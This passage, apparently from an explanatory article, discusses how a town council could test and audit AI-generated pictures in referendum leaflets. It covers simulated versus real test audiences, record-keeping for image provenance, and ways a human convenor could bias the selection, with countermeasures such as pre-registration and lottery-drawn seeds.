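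A simulated panel that judges pictures might also produce convincingly varied comments about the garden while missing real disagreement over whether people like it. In *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, da Silva, Ratto and colleagues (2026) had two vision-language models describe and judge 50 city scenes while playing people of different incomes, politics, genders and personalities. The persona had little effect on how the models described a scene but more on the reasons they gave for judging it good or bad. The paper also cites earlier work in which the judgements varied little between personas. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) likewise found that describing a person to a vision-language model rarely made it answer as that person would.

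Simulations can still reduce the cost of a test with real people. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, call replacing people with simulated responses "unreliable" and study how to combine simulated and real responses. In a simple version, a model predicts each real participant's answer and the researchers analyse the part it failed to predict. If the predictions correlate at 0.5 with the real answers, the test needs about a quarter fewer people (0.5² = 0.25). If the predictions are useless, the council can still use the real results and has spent only a little extra money.

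### Testing before the leaflet goes out

Hausladen and colleagues recommend that cities test their materials on real people before releasing them, and say that those people needn't come from the electorate. Their Lausanne-based experiment was such a test, and it showed that the city's material lacked cost figures. A simulated audience might also have asked about the cost, but it couldn't have shown how many people would need to ask.

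Almost all of those participants approved the redesign, so a town should first check that the people it recruits are divided over its options. Outsiders have never parked in the square, so a picture may influence them more than it would residents. The test is therefore better for comparing two leaflets than for predicting the vote.

If households receive the leaflet three weeks before the vote, the council could also question its test participants again after three weeks. By then, some of the tilt's effect on them may have faded, but they may also have forgotten some of what they learned. Hausladen and colleagues cite a study of a chatbot that answered voters' questions about ballot measures, in which people's gains in knowledge had disappeared a week later.

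The council shouldn't run the test alone, because it may want one of the options to win. A university or the office that runs the election could do it instead. Supporters of each option should agree on the text, the questions and the pass mark beforehand, and whoever runs the test should publish the results even if the pictures fail.

### Records that outsiders can check

An outsider can audit the pictures only if the council keeps a record of how it made them. For each picture, including the rejected ones, the record should contain:

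- the request as the official typed it, and any rewritten version that the system returned
- the name and version of the image model, the date and the settings
- the seed, which is the number that determines the random noise a picture starts from
- any photographs, 3D models or masks that guided the picture
- every later edit, with the name of the person who asked for it
- the reason for rejecting or choosing the picture

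Researchers already keep parts of this record. Dubey and colleagues published their requests and pictures, and Mushkani logged the version of each model and the date of each run. With the same model, settings and seed, an auditor may be able to reproduce a picture. But some commercial systems don't let users set the seed, and Bickley warns that companies can change or retire their models without notice. The council should therefore keep the original image files as well as the instructions for making them.

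### How a convenor could cheat

A convenor who wants the garden to win can use an even-handed image model, pass every swap test, and still print the prettiest of two hundred images of the garden. Passing an inspection is nearly as easy. If the inspectors compare only brightness and crowd size, the convenor can choose a garden image that matches the market image on both but has nicer trees.

The experiment is harder to cheat, but a convenor could still test several tilted sets of pictures and report only the best result. If the test catches a tilted set 80 per cent of the time, one set has a 20 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of five passes is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). The council should register the exact pictures before the test begins, publish every test it runs, and test again if anyone changes a picture afterwards.

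An auditor could use the rejected pictures to detect this kind of selection by asking people from outside the town to rate all two hundred gardens without knowing which one the council printed. If the printed one is among the three most appealing, the council either chose it for its looks or got a result that a random draw would produce only 1.5 per cent of the time. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* measures the bias of automatic scorers in a similar way, by subtracting the result of choosing at random from the result of choosing the highest score.

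This check fails if the convenor made the two hundred garden pictures on a private account and recorded only the one selected. To prevent that, the supporters of each option could agree on the requests in advance and use the numbers from a public lottery draw as the seeds. The council would then have to print whatever the image model produced from those numbers, unless the picture contradicted the proposal or the agreed settings.
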